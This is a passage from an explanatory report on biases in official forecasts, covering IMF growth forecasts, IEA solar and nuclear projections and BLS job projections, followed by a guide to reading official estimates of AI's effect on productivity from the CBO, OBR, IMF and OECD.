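Hellwig also compared the IMF's forecasts with a rule that predicted the same growth for every country, based on the world's average since 1970. Five years ahead, the rule was about as accurate as the IMF. The IMF's economists had given too much weight to last year's growth and too little to the real exchange rate, a measure of how expensive a country is compared with others.

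Overfitting makes forecasts too extreme in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why they are too high on average, though it does explain why outcomes fall short of the most optimistic ones. It is also hard to distinguish from overreaction, since an economist who raises a forecast because of a coincidence will appear to have overreacted to news.

Hellwig's argument also complicates the evidence on budget cuts and credit booms. When data are scarce, a sensible forecaster ignores some variables that matter, because estimating their effects would add more noise than information. The forecaster's errors will then be related to those variables. So even if researchers can predict the errors after decades of data, the forecaster shouldn't necessarily have avoided them.

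### Optimistic people

IMF economists called mission chiefs lead the teams that cover each country, and they change countries every few years. Beaudry and Willems (2018), in *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism*, used these moves to separate a chief's outlook from a country's circumstances. They identified 705 chiefs since 1990 from travel records and staff reports, and 475 of them had covered more than one country.

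Beaudry and Willems judged each chief by their forecasts for other countries. For a chief who had covered Albania, Rwanda and Thailand, they used the errors for Albania and Thailand to predict optimism about Rwanda. A chief whose earlier forecasts had been one point more optimistic than expected made three-year forecasts for a new country that were about 0.1 points more optimistic. The effect is small, but it suggests that some chiefs are more optimistic than others wherever they work. The true effect is probably larger, because most chiefs covered too few countries to measure their outlook precisely. The difference may not be honest error, since Beaudry and Willems note that some chiefs may see strategic reasons to be optimistic.

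Beaudry and Willems then asked whether optimism harms the economy. This is hard to test because an unexpected recession makes any earlier forecast look too optimistic. The IMF's rotation of staff between countries helps to solve this problem, provided that it doesn't send optimists to countries already heading for trouble. They found that overestimating growth by one percentage point a year raised the chance of a recession three years later by about 8 percentage points, from an average of 25%.

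That figure also relies on a second measure of optimism, the error in the team's forecast for the following year, which is less clearly random than rotation. Rotation alone gives an estimated increase of 14 to 17 points, but that estimate is much less precise. The American Economic Association's *The downside of great expectations* (2022) reports that, in the version they published later, overestimating growth by one point a year reduced growth three years later by about one point.

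The likely reason is debt. After more optimistic forecasts, governments, companies and households borrowed more relative to GDP, and investment's share of GDP fell. Portugal's government and private sector also borrowed heavily in the early 2000s because they expected closer ties with the rest of Europe to bring growth, but the financial crisis came before the growth did.

Beaudry and Willems assume that IMF mission chiefs affect the economy only through their forecasts. But chiefs also advise governments, and an optimist might recommend looser budgets or make fewer demands. Beaudry and Willems found that a chief's optimism had no clear effect in advanced economies, where governments have many other forecasts, and took this as support for their assumption. Those governments probably also depend less on the IMF's advice, so the finding doesn't rule out an effect through advice.

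### Deception and self-deception

The argument about intent is fiercest over public construction projects, where the errors are very large. Flyvbjerg (2006) reports in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* that rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average, after allowing for inflation, and attracted about half the expected passengers. Bridges and tunnels cost 34% more than forecast, and roads 20% more. Cost forecasts hadn't improved in 70 years.

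Flyvbjerg argues by elimination that planners distort forecasts deliberately. If poor data and crude models were to blame, the errors would fall on both sides of zero and shrink as methods improved, but neither happened. Honest optimism might explain beginners' mistakes, but *Delusions of Success* (Flyvbjerg, 2003) argues that whole professions would have learned from their errors after several decades. The remaining explanation is that projects compete for money, so planners exaggerate benefits and understate costs to win approval, and they face only minor penalties when the truth comes out. Flyvbjerg adds that interviews with forecasters support this account.

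Flyvbjerg was responding to Dan Lovallo and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who blamed optimistic forecasts on the planning fallacy, in which people planning a project concentrate on its details and forget to ask how similar projects turned out. Kahneman once belonged to a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked about comparable teams, one member, an expert on curriculum development, said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this all along but hadn't used it when estimating. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

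A profession's failure to learn is weaker evidence of lying than Flyvbjerg suggests if experts can overlook what they already know. Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky found that errors of judgement still tempt people who know about them. A railway can also take so long to build that its forecasters have moved to other jobs before anyone counts the passengers.

Selection can produce the same result without lying or wishful thinking. Suppose ten cities each make an honest estimate of the cost of a tram line, some too high and some too low, and the government funds the three that look like the best value. It will tend to choose cities that underestimated their costs. The funded lines will run over budget on average, and this will continue as long as the government chooses projects this way.

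By 2006 Flyvbjerg had accepted that both self-deception and deliberate distortion are needed to explain optimistic forecasts. Self-deception matters most where political pressure is weak, and deliberate distortion where it is strong. The two can also work together. A minister who wants a high forecast can get one without asking anyone to lie, by appointing an economist who sincerely expects rapid growth.

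### What to ask a forecaster

The cause matters because better methods fix honest error but not a forecast that someone wants to be high. Suppose a finance ministry has been overlooking credit booms. Its economists add bank lending to their model, the growth forecast falls from 2.5% to 1.9%, and future errors get smaller. But if the minister needs 2.5% to comply with a budget rule, someone will probably raise the forecast again by assuming stronger exports. Flyvbjerg makes the same point about executives, who gladly correct honest mistakes but have little reason to correct deliberate ones.

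An outsider can rarely prove intent, but can usually find out what incentives a forecaster has. It helps to ask first who appoints the forecaster, who can dismiss them, and who sees the number before publication. A forecaster whose job depends on the minister has a reason to please them. Formal independence doesn't remove every source of pressure. The IMF, for example, has to agree its programme forecasts with the borrowing government, and both sides may want the loan to go ahead.

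The next question is what decision the forecast makes possible, such as approval of an IMF loan that requires sustainable debt. A reader can then check how much lower the forecast could be before the decision changed. If growth of 2.5% allows a tax cut and 2.4% doesn't, a forecast of exactly 2.5% deserves a close look. A reader can also check whether the same body was less optimistic when no decision depended on its forecast.

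The last question is who bears the consequences if the forecast is wrong. *Political cycles* models a government that chooses its growth forecast by weighing the votes it gains from looking competent against a larger deficit and a damaged reputation. In the model, the government forecasts optimistically because voters reward the promise before they see the result. An IMF mission chief who makes a five-year forecast will often be working on another country when the five years are up, while the people of the first country are left with the debt if the forecast was too high.

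## How public bodies have forecast earlier technologies

Official growth forecasts have tended to be too high several years ahead, while public bodies' forecasts about technologies have had very large errors in both directions. Which record is the better guide to official forecasts about AI depends on the reference class, meaning the set of similar past cases whose results a forecaster uses to predict a new one. Using growth forecasts as the reference class would suggest that AI forecasts will also be too high. But AI is also a technology, and the price and use of a technology can change much faster than the output of a whole economy.

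### Solar power

The best-known case is solar power forecasting by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises its mostly rich member governments. Its annual *World Energy Outlook* sets out several scenarios for the coming decades. For years its central scenario, which assumed roughly the policies governments had adopted or announced, showed annual solar installations staying flat or falling.

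The table compares three of these projections with what happened, in gigawatts (GW; one GW is about the output of a large nuclear reactor). The projections come from DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018), Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024) and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The figure for 2025 comes from *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026) by IEA PVPS, a solar research programme set up under the IEA.

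| Date of projection | Projected installations per year | Actual installations |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Under 10 GW | 97 GW in 2017 |
| Early 2016 | 50 GW, levelling off from 2017 | 97 GW in 2017 |
| 2018 | Declining steadily, to 90 GW by 2035 | About 690 GW in 2025 |

The 2010 edition forecast that the world's total solar capacity would be around 85 GW in 2017. The actual figure was 402 GW, about 317 GW more than forecast.

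The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra plots the IEA's successive solar forecasts on one chart, where they form a row of nearly flat lines beside a steep curve of actual installations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017) quotes Hoekstra as writing that every edition since 2002 had assumed that the industry "would hardly grow or even contract". The energy researcher Koomey noted in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA raised its starting point every year to match the latest data but never seemed to change the slope.

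Each edition repeated the assumption that had failed in the one before, so these errors are closer to one large mistake than to twenty independent ones.

### Falling costs and compounding growth

Critics blame a method that couldn't represent a feedback loop. Factories get better at making solar panels as they make more of them, so prices fall, so people buy more panels. Engineers call the first part of the loop Wright's law:

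cost = starting cost × (total produced so far ÷ total produced at the start)^(−b)

According to Creutzig (2017), in *Why solar keeps being underestimated*, each doubling of installed capacity cut the cost of solar modules by around 23%. If the world had kept installing 100 GW a year for twenty years from the end of 2017, total capacity would have risen sixfold, from 400 to 2,400 GW. With the same 23% cut per doubling, modules would have cost about half as much. Koomey asked why nobody would buy more of them at that price. Koomey thought the IEA seemed to treat policy as the main driver of installations, but that even then it was odd for growth to stop at once when policies stayed in place.

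The assumed costs were out of date too. pv magazine's *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO* (2015) reported a complaint from the Energy Watch Group, which campaigns for renewable energy, that solar had already reached the costs the IEA assumed for 2025–2040. This kind of error is still common elsewhere. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) found that 85% of the scenarios in a database that the UN's climate panel uses had solar costs above the paper's own median forecast. Its wind forecasts agreed well with the scenarios.

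Creutzig found that between 1998 and 2010 the IEA expected solar capacity to grow by 16–32% a year, while the actual average was 38%. Because growth compounds, ten years at 19%, a rate within the IEA's range, would multiply capacity by 5.7, while ten years at 38% would multiply it by 25.

The IEA explained its caution in 2019 in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* Installations had been growing by 27% a year, and at that rate they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, more than six times the capacity of all the power plants built in 2015. The combined policy goals of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India required only about 70 GW a year. Solar power also loses value as its share rises, because all the panels produce at midday. Onshore wind had become cheaper, yet annual installations fell from 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW in 2017, so low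 costs evidently didn't guarantee growth.

Installations grew by nearly 28% a year over the eight years to 2025, slightly faster than the 27% rate the IEA had found implausible. Early figures seemed to support the IEA's doubts, because the world installed about 135 GW in 2020, a third less than 27% annual growth implied. But in 2025 it installed about 690 GW, compared with the 656 GW or so that this growth rate implied.

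Extrapolating a trend can also fail. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013 and would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027 if that growth continued. The paper offered this only as an illustration, with caveats. At 28% a year, the same calculation gives about 5%. A forecaster who accepts that growth compounds still has to guess the rate and when it will slow, and a modest error in either can change the answer several-fold.

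### "Scenarios, not forecasts"

The IEA usually replies that critics misunderstand the outlook. A spokesperson told DW that the outlook contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions", based on actual government policies. A scenario based on those policies hasn't failed if governments later adopt stronger ones.

This is partly fair for the early editions. In 2008, China's target for solar capacity in 2020 was 1.8 GW. By the end of 2016, the target had risen to 105 GW. An outlook based on the policies stated in 2010 could not have included the higher target.

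The IEA's scenarios were too low even when they assumed ambitious policies. In the climate scenario it described in 2019, the leading regions installed about 120 GW of solar a year until 2030, far below what they install now. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer, of LUT University in Finland, reviewed every IEA outlook from 1993 to 2022 and summarised the results in pv magazine. In the 2022 net-zero scenario, annual solar installations peaked at 657 GW, in 2040. The world reached roughly that rate in 2025. (The IEA's scenarios generally count the power a solar plant can feed into the grid, which is a little less than the rated output of its panels, so small gaps between these figures are not meaningful.) The comparison is not conclusive, because a net-zero scenario shows one route to a target and needn't use as much solar as possible. But it suggests that the IEA misjudged how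 solar responds to policy and price, as well as which policies governments would adopt.

A simpler test is the IEA's separate five-year forecast for renewable energy, which the reply doesn't cover. In 2020 the IEA expected solar installations to fall from 109 GW in 2019 to just over 90 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*, but they rose to about 135 GW. The pandemic made that year unusually hard to predict. In May 2021, only six months after its previous forecast, the IEA raised its forecast for growth in wind and solar by 25%, as Evans (2021) reported in *'Exceptional new normal'*.

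So the distinction between a scenario and a forecast excuses some of the IEA's errors, but not most of them. The distinction also matters less in practice than the IEA implies, because governments and investors plan with these numbers either way. According to Creutzig, climate modellers often calibrate their own scenarios to the IEA's.

The same review by Lopez and colleagues found that the outlooks were largely accurate about total energy demand, which changes slowly, much more like GDP than solar power.

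### The return of the current-policies scenario

In 2020 the IEA dropped a scenario that counted only policies already in law, because it was "difficult to imagine" such a path "prevailing in today's circumstances". It brought the scenario back in November 2025, according to *IEA: Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (Evans and Nam, 2025). Demand for oil and gas keeps rising until 2050 in this scenario, whereas oil peaks around 2030 and gas by 2035 in the stated-policies scenario, which also counts firm plans.

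The United States, which pays 14% of the IEA's budget, had been pressing for a change. In July 2025 its energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the IEA's modelling of a fossil-fuel peak "total nonsense" and said the US would either reform the agency or withdraw, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025). The IEA said it made the change because uncertainty had grown and all its member governments had expressed interest in multiple scenarios. It didn't answer when Inside Climate News asked whether US pressure had played a part.

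Evans and Nam attribute the scenario's revival to that pressure. Beer (2025), in *IEA Puts 'Poison on the Menu' But Maintains Net-Zero Scenario*, reports that the head of the research group Climate Analytics called it a "zombie scenario". By contrast, NCEA's *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* welcomed it as a more realistic baseline than scenarios built on promises. The timing of the revival and the scenario's position at the start of the report are both consistent with pressure. But the IEA also kept the scenarios that Washington disliked, and none of this evidence shows what its staff would have done without the pressure.

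The scenario's name is misleading, because the scenario differs from the stated-policies scenario in its assumptions about technology as well as policy. In an article for RiEnergia, the IEA's Laura Cozzi described it as taking "a cautious view" of how fast new energy technology spreads. For example, it assumes that electric cars' share of sales never rises in India or the United States. Readers therefore can't attribute the gap between the two scenarios to policy alone.

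Its solar projection also resembles earlier ones. According to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*, annual installations stay at about their 2024 level, averaging 540 GW until 2035, compared with 650 GW under stated policies. Installations in 2025 exceeded both averages.

The IEA's 2026 outlook keeps the current-policies scenario. Its main scenarios changed little despite the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, but the IEA added a separate case in which governments' response to the shock makes oil and gas decline faster (Evans (2026), in *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*).

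A flat projection of annual solar installations may be more accurate this time. In October 2025 the IEA cut its forecast for growth in renewable capacity by 2030 from 5,500 to 4,600 GW, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China, according to RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook*. In November 2026 it forecast 3,600 GW of new solar between 2026 and 2031, or about 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). The research firm GlobalData expects installations to fall in 2026 for the first time since 2018 and then recover (Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time*). Readers who raise every IEA forecast because its past solar forecasts were too low might now overcorrect.

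### Nuclear power

The outlook that underestimated solar in 2010 also overestimated nuclear power. It projected 470 GW of nuclear capacity by the end of 2017, a third more than the actual figure of 353 GW reported by DW. Some of that error was bad luck, because the Fukushima accident in March 2011 led Japan and Germany to shut reactors. But Sven Teske's review of the outlooks since 2000, summarised in the University of Technology Sydney's *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000–2020*, found that they had overestimated nuclear power, fossil fuels and carbon capture, and underestimated renewables.

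Teske thinks the scenarios are biased towards futures that disturb the fossil-fuel industry as little as possible, and told DW of having heard unofficially that someone had "basically dictated" the amount of nuclear power in them. The nuclear claim is second-hand, and Teske is a long-standing critic who models renewable energy professionally.

Forecasters with different interests also underestimated solar. Greenpeace, which wanted solar to succeed, published scenarios in 2007–10 that were too low. Private firms whose clients pay for accuracy also forecast too little. In 2019 Wood Mackenzie expected annual installations to reach no more than 120–125 GW through 2024, a level the industry passed in 2020, according to PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions*. Political pressure may have made the IEA's forecasts worse, but the shared error suggests that the main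 cause was method.

For nuclear power, interests probably matter more. A reactor is a large construction project, so its promoters have the same incentives to promise low costs and early completion that Flyvbjerg described for railways. Governments that have committed themselves to a reactor programme also want a high forecast. Solar panels are small and mass-produced, so manufacturers can learn from making millions of them in the time it takes to build one reactor.

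### Jobs by occupation

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment in several hundred occupations ten years ahead. When it evaluated its projections for 1996–2006, it found that they had been more accurate than naive models, although it had not foreseen the housing bubble or the rise in oil prices. Its 2001 projection for 2010 was much less accurate, at about 168 million jobs when the actual number was about 143 million. The BLS assumes full employment in the target year, but 2010 came just after a deep recession. The occupational figures have to add up to the total, so they were also too high on average.

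The BLS examines the effects of AI one occupation at a time. In its projections for 2023–33, it expected employment of insurance claims adjusters to fall by 4.4% and of customer service representatives by 5%, partly because AI can do some of their work. It expected employment of software developers to grow by 17.9%, compared with 4% for all occupations, reasoning that demand for software would keep rising.

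Developer employment depends on whether demand for software grows faster than productivity. If AI lets each developer write twice as much software and customers want three times as much, employment grows by half. If they want only 50% more, it falls by a quarter. The BLS reasons that new technologies have usually changed employment gradually, which is true of most of its record. But the same assumption failed for solar power, and a mistake about the pace of AI could make the BLS projection too high or too low.

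### Choosing a reference class for AI

The direction of these errors depended more on who gained from a high number and whether the method could represent compounding growth than on whether the forecast was official. Forecasts tended to be too high when a high number helped a government balance its budget or justify a project. They were too low when costs fell as production grew and forecasters used models that didn't include this effect, even when those forecasters would have welcomed a higher number.

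An official document about AI may contain several forecasts that belong with different records.

| Forecast about AI | Closest record | Usual direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Its effect on national growth, several years ahead | Growth and budget forecasts | Too high |
| The price and use of AI systems | Solar power | Too low |
| When data centres and their power stations will open | Nuclear plants and railways | Too high for capacity, too low for cost |
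| Employment in an occupation | BLS projections | No reliable direction |

Forecasts of AI capabilities have often been too low, so they most closely resemble forecasts of solar power. But solar is famous because its forecasts were so far off, and anyone who uses it as the only comparison is choosing a case by its outcome. Forecasts for carbon capture were enthusiastic, and the technology fell short of them.

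The growth row is also less reliable than it looks. Past growth forecasts were too high in economies where no technology was improving nearly as fast as AI. If a finance ministry assumes that AI will spread slowly but also wants a high growth figure for its budget, the first error will lower its forecast and the second will raise it, and a reader can't tell from the historical average which is larger.

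## How to read an official forecast of AI's economic effects

Most official forecasts of AI's effect on growth multiply three estimates. A reader who knows the three can change any of them and see the effect on the forecast. This is useful because past errors don't settle whether a forecast is too high or too low.

### Three estimates multiplied together

The calculation is

gain in productivity = share of tasks AI can do × share of those tasks where firms adopt it × average cost saving

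Economists divide each occupation into tasks, weight the tasks by cost, and judge which ones AI could do or speed up. The consultancy BCG used this method to estimate AI's value to Britain, and traces it to 2003 research that divided work into tasks for people and tasks for machines. In 2023 other economists applied it to generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code. They scored each occupation by how many of its tasks GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could help with.

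Multiplying the percentage saving on a set of tasks by those tasks' share of total costs gives the percentage saving for the whole economy. If tasks that make up 10% of an economy's costs become 20% cheaper, the same output costs 2% less, and the economy can use the freed resources to produce about 2% more.

The best-known version is *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Drawing on earlier studies, Acemoglu assumed that AI could do or help with about 20% of tasks, and that firms would find it profitable within ten years for about 23% of those. That comes to 4.6% of all tasks. AI saved 27% of labour costs on average, but labour makes up only a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving on each task was 14.4%. The gain is then

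0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66% over ten years

The table compares this with a more generous set of inputs, chosen only for illustration.

| | Acemoglu | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do | 20% | 35% |
| Share of those where firms adopt it | 23% | 40% |
| Average cost saving | 14.4% | 30% |
| Total gain after ten years | 0.66% | 4.2% |
| Gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.41 points |

None of the illustrative inputs is much more than twice Acemoglu's, but the result is over six times as large. Two economists who disagree only moderately about each input can therefore publish very different forecasts.

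The errors are also lopsided. Suppose each of Acemoglu's three inputs is equally likely to be half the right value or double it, and all three are wrong in the same direction, because better AI can do more tasks, saves more on each and attracts more users. The true gain is then either 0.08% or 5.3%, an average of 2.7%. Multiplying three best guesses gives a middle outcome, which is well below the average that a long-term budget needs.

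Forecasters who agree about AI can still get different results because of two details. The first is whether the saving applies to labour costs or to all costs. If the 30% in the illustration were a saving in labour costs, the gain would be only about 2.2%.

The other is which kind of productivity is meant. The calculation gives total factor productivity, the output growth that more labour and capital don't explain. Higher total factor productivity makes investment more profitable, so firms usually add equipment, and output per hour rises further. In the high-productivity scenario in the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), total factor productivity grows 0.3 points a year faster than in the baseline, and the extra capital this attracts adds another 0.1 points to growth in output per hour. A newspaper could report the same scenario as raising annual productivity growth by either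 0.3 or 0.4 points.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation includes only tasks that people already do, so it leaves out a new drug or a service that nobody could previously afford, however valuable.

Faster research is probably the largest omission. Suppose total factor productivity would grow by 0.8% a year without AI, and AI makes research a quarter more productive. If growth rises in proportion, that adds 0.2 points a year, or about 2% after ten years, which is three times Acemoglu's estimate. The extra growth also continues for as long as research stays faster, whereas a cost saving raises output only once. But discoveries take years to reach ordinary firms, so little of this might show up within a five-year forecast.

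A forecast may also leave out later improvements in AI. The studies behind Acemoglu's inputs tested systems available in 2023 or earlier. Anyone who keeps those inputs fixed for ten years is forecasting how far the AI of 2023 will spread, but models released since then can do many tasks GPT-4 couldn't.

Some omissions make the result too high. The calculation assumes that people soon find equally useful work when AI takes over their tasks, but a 58-year-old translator may not. It also leaves out much of the cost of reorganising a company around a new tool. Acemoglu argued that the early studies covered tasks unusually easy for AI to learn, and for that reason he lowered the estimate to just over half a percent.

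The formula is also an approximation that works only for small changes, so it becomes less reliable as AI's predicted effect grows. At 4.2% the error is trivial. But if AI halved the cost of producing everything, the same resources could produce twice as much, a gain of 100%, while the formula gives 50%.

Finally, building data centres adds to GDP now, whether or not the AI inside them ever raises productivity. Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, reports that IMF economists think the AI boom is offsetting damage from expensive oil and gas, and that the IMF's October forecast assumes the boom will moderate. If the boom continues, growth could beat the forecast in 2027 without any improvement in productivity. Growth could also fall short because AI shares crash, even if the technology works as the IMF expected. Growth over the next year or two is therefore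 a poor test of views on AI and productivity.

### The official figures side by side

In its baseline published in February, the CBO (2026) expects wider adoption of generative AI by firms to raise annual productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points. The forecast uses economic data up to 3 December 2025, so it does not account for any effects of AI since then.

In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) analysed AI in its November 2025 paper, *Forecasting productivity*. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain's Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported the most striking figure, a boost to productivity growth of as much as 0.8 percentage points within ten years, mostly in the second half of the decade. Resultsense (2025), a business website, reported that the OBR expects AI to add only 0.2 points to productivity growth by 2030, which is the figure that matters for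 the budget.

The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, left the underlying judgement unchanged, with total factor productivity growth reaching 0.8% in 2030. This 0.8% is growth from all sources and is unrelated to the 0.8 points that AI alone might add in the optimistic case.

The IMF said in January 2026 that AI could raise world growth above its forecast by 0.1 to 0.8 points a year in the medium term, depending on how fast AI spreads and how well prepared countries are. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* cites OECD figures for Britain that put the gain in labour productivity growth at 0.4 to 1.2 points a year over the next decade.

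*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a January 2026 paper by White House economists, reviews other people's estimates of AI's economic effect, which range from 1% to more than 45% of GDP. These estimates are separate from the administration's own forecast of about 3% growth.

| Body | Date | Effect of AI | Horizon | Kind of number | Assumed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | February 2026 | About 0.1 points a year | To 2036 | Baseline | Wider use of generative AI |
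| OBR, central | November 2025 | 0.2 points by 2030 | Five years | Baseline | Gradual adoption |
| OBR, upper | November 2025 | Up to 0.8 points | Ten years | Optimistic case | Large gains, mostly after 2030 |
| IMF | January 2026 | 0.1 to 0.8 points a year | Medium term | Possible gain above the forecast | Depends on adoption and readiness |
| OECD, for Britain | 2025 | 0.4 to 1.2 points a year | Ten years | Range of scenarios | From slow adoption to fast adoption of better AI |
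| White House economists | January 2026 | 1% to over 45% of GDP | Varies | Survey of estimates | Varies |

Only the CBO's figure and the OBR's central one are forecasts in the strict sense, and they are among the lowest in the table.

Comparing the figures also requires converting them to the same units. A total gain of 45% over ten years is 3.8 points a year, which can be compared directly with 0.8 points. A total gain of 1% over the same period is 0.1 points a year, so the lowest estimate in the White House survey is roughly the same as the CBO's forecast.

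Two official figures for Britain are harder to reconcile. If the OBR's estimate of AI's effect on annual productivity growth rises steadily from zero in 2025 to 0.2 percentage points in 2030, AI adds about 0.6% to output per hour over those five years. Gains in the OECD's range would add between 2% and 6% over the same period if they came evenly. The gains may come late, and the two bodies may measure productivity differently, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this wide. The government quotes the OECD in a document promoting the benefits of AI but relies on the OBR for its budget.

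Some large official numbers are not forecasts of growth. Kurtenbach quotes the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, as estimating that AI will affect around 40% of jobs worldwide by augmenting, downgrading or eliminating them. This estimate supplies only the first of the three inputs. Without figures for adoption and savings, readers can't tell from it how much output will rise or how many people will lose their jobs.

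### Where the CBO could be wrong

The CBO's AI assumption looks too low. AI systems have improved a great deal since December 2025, which raises both the share of tasks they can do and how much they save on each. Adoption is less certain. Federal Reserve staff found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms still used it lightly or not at all (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026).

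The rest of its productivity forecast could be too high. American output per hour has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, compared with 1.3% in 2013–19. Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, argues that AI had nothing to do with the faster growth. Luck says firms kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic, and productivity rose as they returned to normal staffing.

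*美国生产率增长非AI驱动，财政决策或存万亿级债务风险* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, summarises Luck's evidence. Total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, once adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Firms' hoarding of workers helped explain which industries' productivity growth sped up, while six measures of exposure to AI did not. Carollo and colleagues also concluded that the pickup in productivity growth probably had causes that predate generative AI.

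According to the summary, the CBO mistakes this temporary improvement for a benefit of AI, and the government could have to borrow up to $2.2 trillion more over ten years. But by the summary's own figures, each 0.1 points of productivity growth changes ten-year deficits by about $300 billion. If the CBO's entire AI assumption were wrong, deficits would therefore rise by about $300 billion, little more than 1% of the projected total. Reaching $2.2 trillion would take a shortfall in productivity growth of about 0.7 points a year, so most of that risk must come from the rest of the productivity forecast.

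Adding AI also didn't make the CBO's overall growth forecast more optimistic. Beyond 2026, the CBO projects about the same growth as it did in January 2025, because other changes, such as slower growth in the labour force, offset the gain from AI. A critic looking only at the GDP forecast would therefore miss the AI assumption.

Finding no effect in the data so far is weak evidence against a forecast this small. If productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one point, the number of years needed to detect a change of 0.1 points reliably is

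(2.8 × 1 ÷ 0.1)² = 784

An effect of one point would take about eight years to detect. Comparing industries, as Luck did, is a more powerful test, and its results are evidence against the claim that AI has already transformed productivity. They are much weaker evidence about 2030, especially as Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June.

### Where the OBR could be wrong

The OBR has better data on adoption. In September 2026, 30% of British businesses reported using at least one type of AI, up from 15% two years earlier. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, in which the ratio of users to non-users grows at a steady rate. If AI adoption follows such a curve, these two figures imply that 40% of firms will use AI by late 2027 and about 70% by 2030.

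Two survey results are weak evidence for an adoption curve. A firm also counts as a user even if only one employee drafts advertisements with a chatbot, so the share of suitable tasks that firms do with AI must be much lower than 30%. Even so, a forecaster who assumed in 2024 that adoption would take a decade to reach 40% should now doubt that assumption.

The OBR also looked for AI's effect by industry. Output per worker in information and communication grew 7.6% a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, compared with 5.6% before the pandemic. Growth also sped up in professional and scientific services, from 1.1% to 3.7%. But it sped up in hotels and restaurants too, where AI probably matters less, and slowed in finance from 2.5% to 0.3%. The OBR treats wider adoption of AI as a reason growth might beat its forecast, but so far it hasn't raised the forecast.

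That caution is defensible for a single year's data. The risk is that the OBR repeats the mistake the IEA made with solar power, updating its starting point but not its trend. AI in 2026 can do more tasks than it could in November 2025, and more firms use it. An unchanged forecast makes sense only if the OBR had already expected these changes or has become more pessimistic about something else.

The OBR's long-run scenarios allow for only a limited effect from AI. In July it cited estimates of AI's contribution that ranged from under 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points a year. In its baseline for the next 50 years, total factor productivity growth rises from 0.8% to 1.0%, partly because of AI. Growth reaches 1.3% in the high-productivity scenario and falls to 0.2% in the low one.

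The low scenario is 0.8 points below the baseline and the high one only 0.3 above it. The OBR based both on periods of British history, which is sensible for most purposes but means that even the high scenario doesn't cover the upper estimates for AI. A pension fund that tested its plans against both scenarios would be better prepared for stagnation than for a boom.

In September 2026 Britain's statistical office published a new measure of hours worked, which raises estimated productivity growth between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year. The revision is three times the AI effect the OBR reportedly expects in 2030, and it makes some of the OBR's older forecasts look less optimistic than they did. But it changes little for the public finances, because people worked fewer hours than previously estimated, and growth in output per worker rises only from 0.6% to 0.7%.

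Tax revenue also depends on who earns the extra income. The OBR notes that wages are taxed at a higher effective rate than any other tax base. Suppose the government collects 40% of wages and 25% of profits, and AI raises profits by £20 billion while reducing wages by £10 billion. National income rises by £10 billion, but tax revenue rises by only £1 billion. A finance ministry could therefore forecast AI's effect on growth correctly and still greatly overestimate tax revenue.

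### Where the wider ranges could be wrong

The OECD's estimates, by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, come from scenarios that differ in how quickly firms adopt AI and how much its abilities expand. Events in 2026 have made the assumption of better AI look more realistic, but they have supported the assumption of fast adoption less, because it requires firms to use AI throughout their work and not just buy it. The top of the range could therefore still be too high for the next decade, even if the OECD forecasts the technology well.

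The IMF's range is for the whole world, so it doesn't show the large differences between countries. According to Kurtenbach, the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for computer chips and other AI equipment. That measures where companies are building data centres, but it is an imperfect guide to who will benefit, because a country can rent AI from abroad. Still, a finance ministry in a poor country with unreliable electricity shouldn't add the IMF's 0.8 points to its own growth forecast. The lower end of the range may be too cautious for the United States and about right for much of Africa.

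The main danger with the White House survey is that a politician can attribute the 45% figure to government economists, who only reported that someone else had estimated it. The introduction also says that the administration is "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance", so the administration has an interest in large numbers.

However, the White House economists also point out that future AI will probably be very different from today's, which most forecasters neglect. Low estimates based on the AI of 2023 are now much less convincing. That raises the sensible central estimate, but it doesn't make a 45% gain likely, because firms would also have to reorganise far faster than they have so far.

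### Savings in public services

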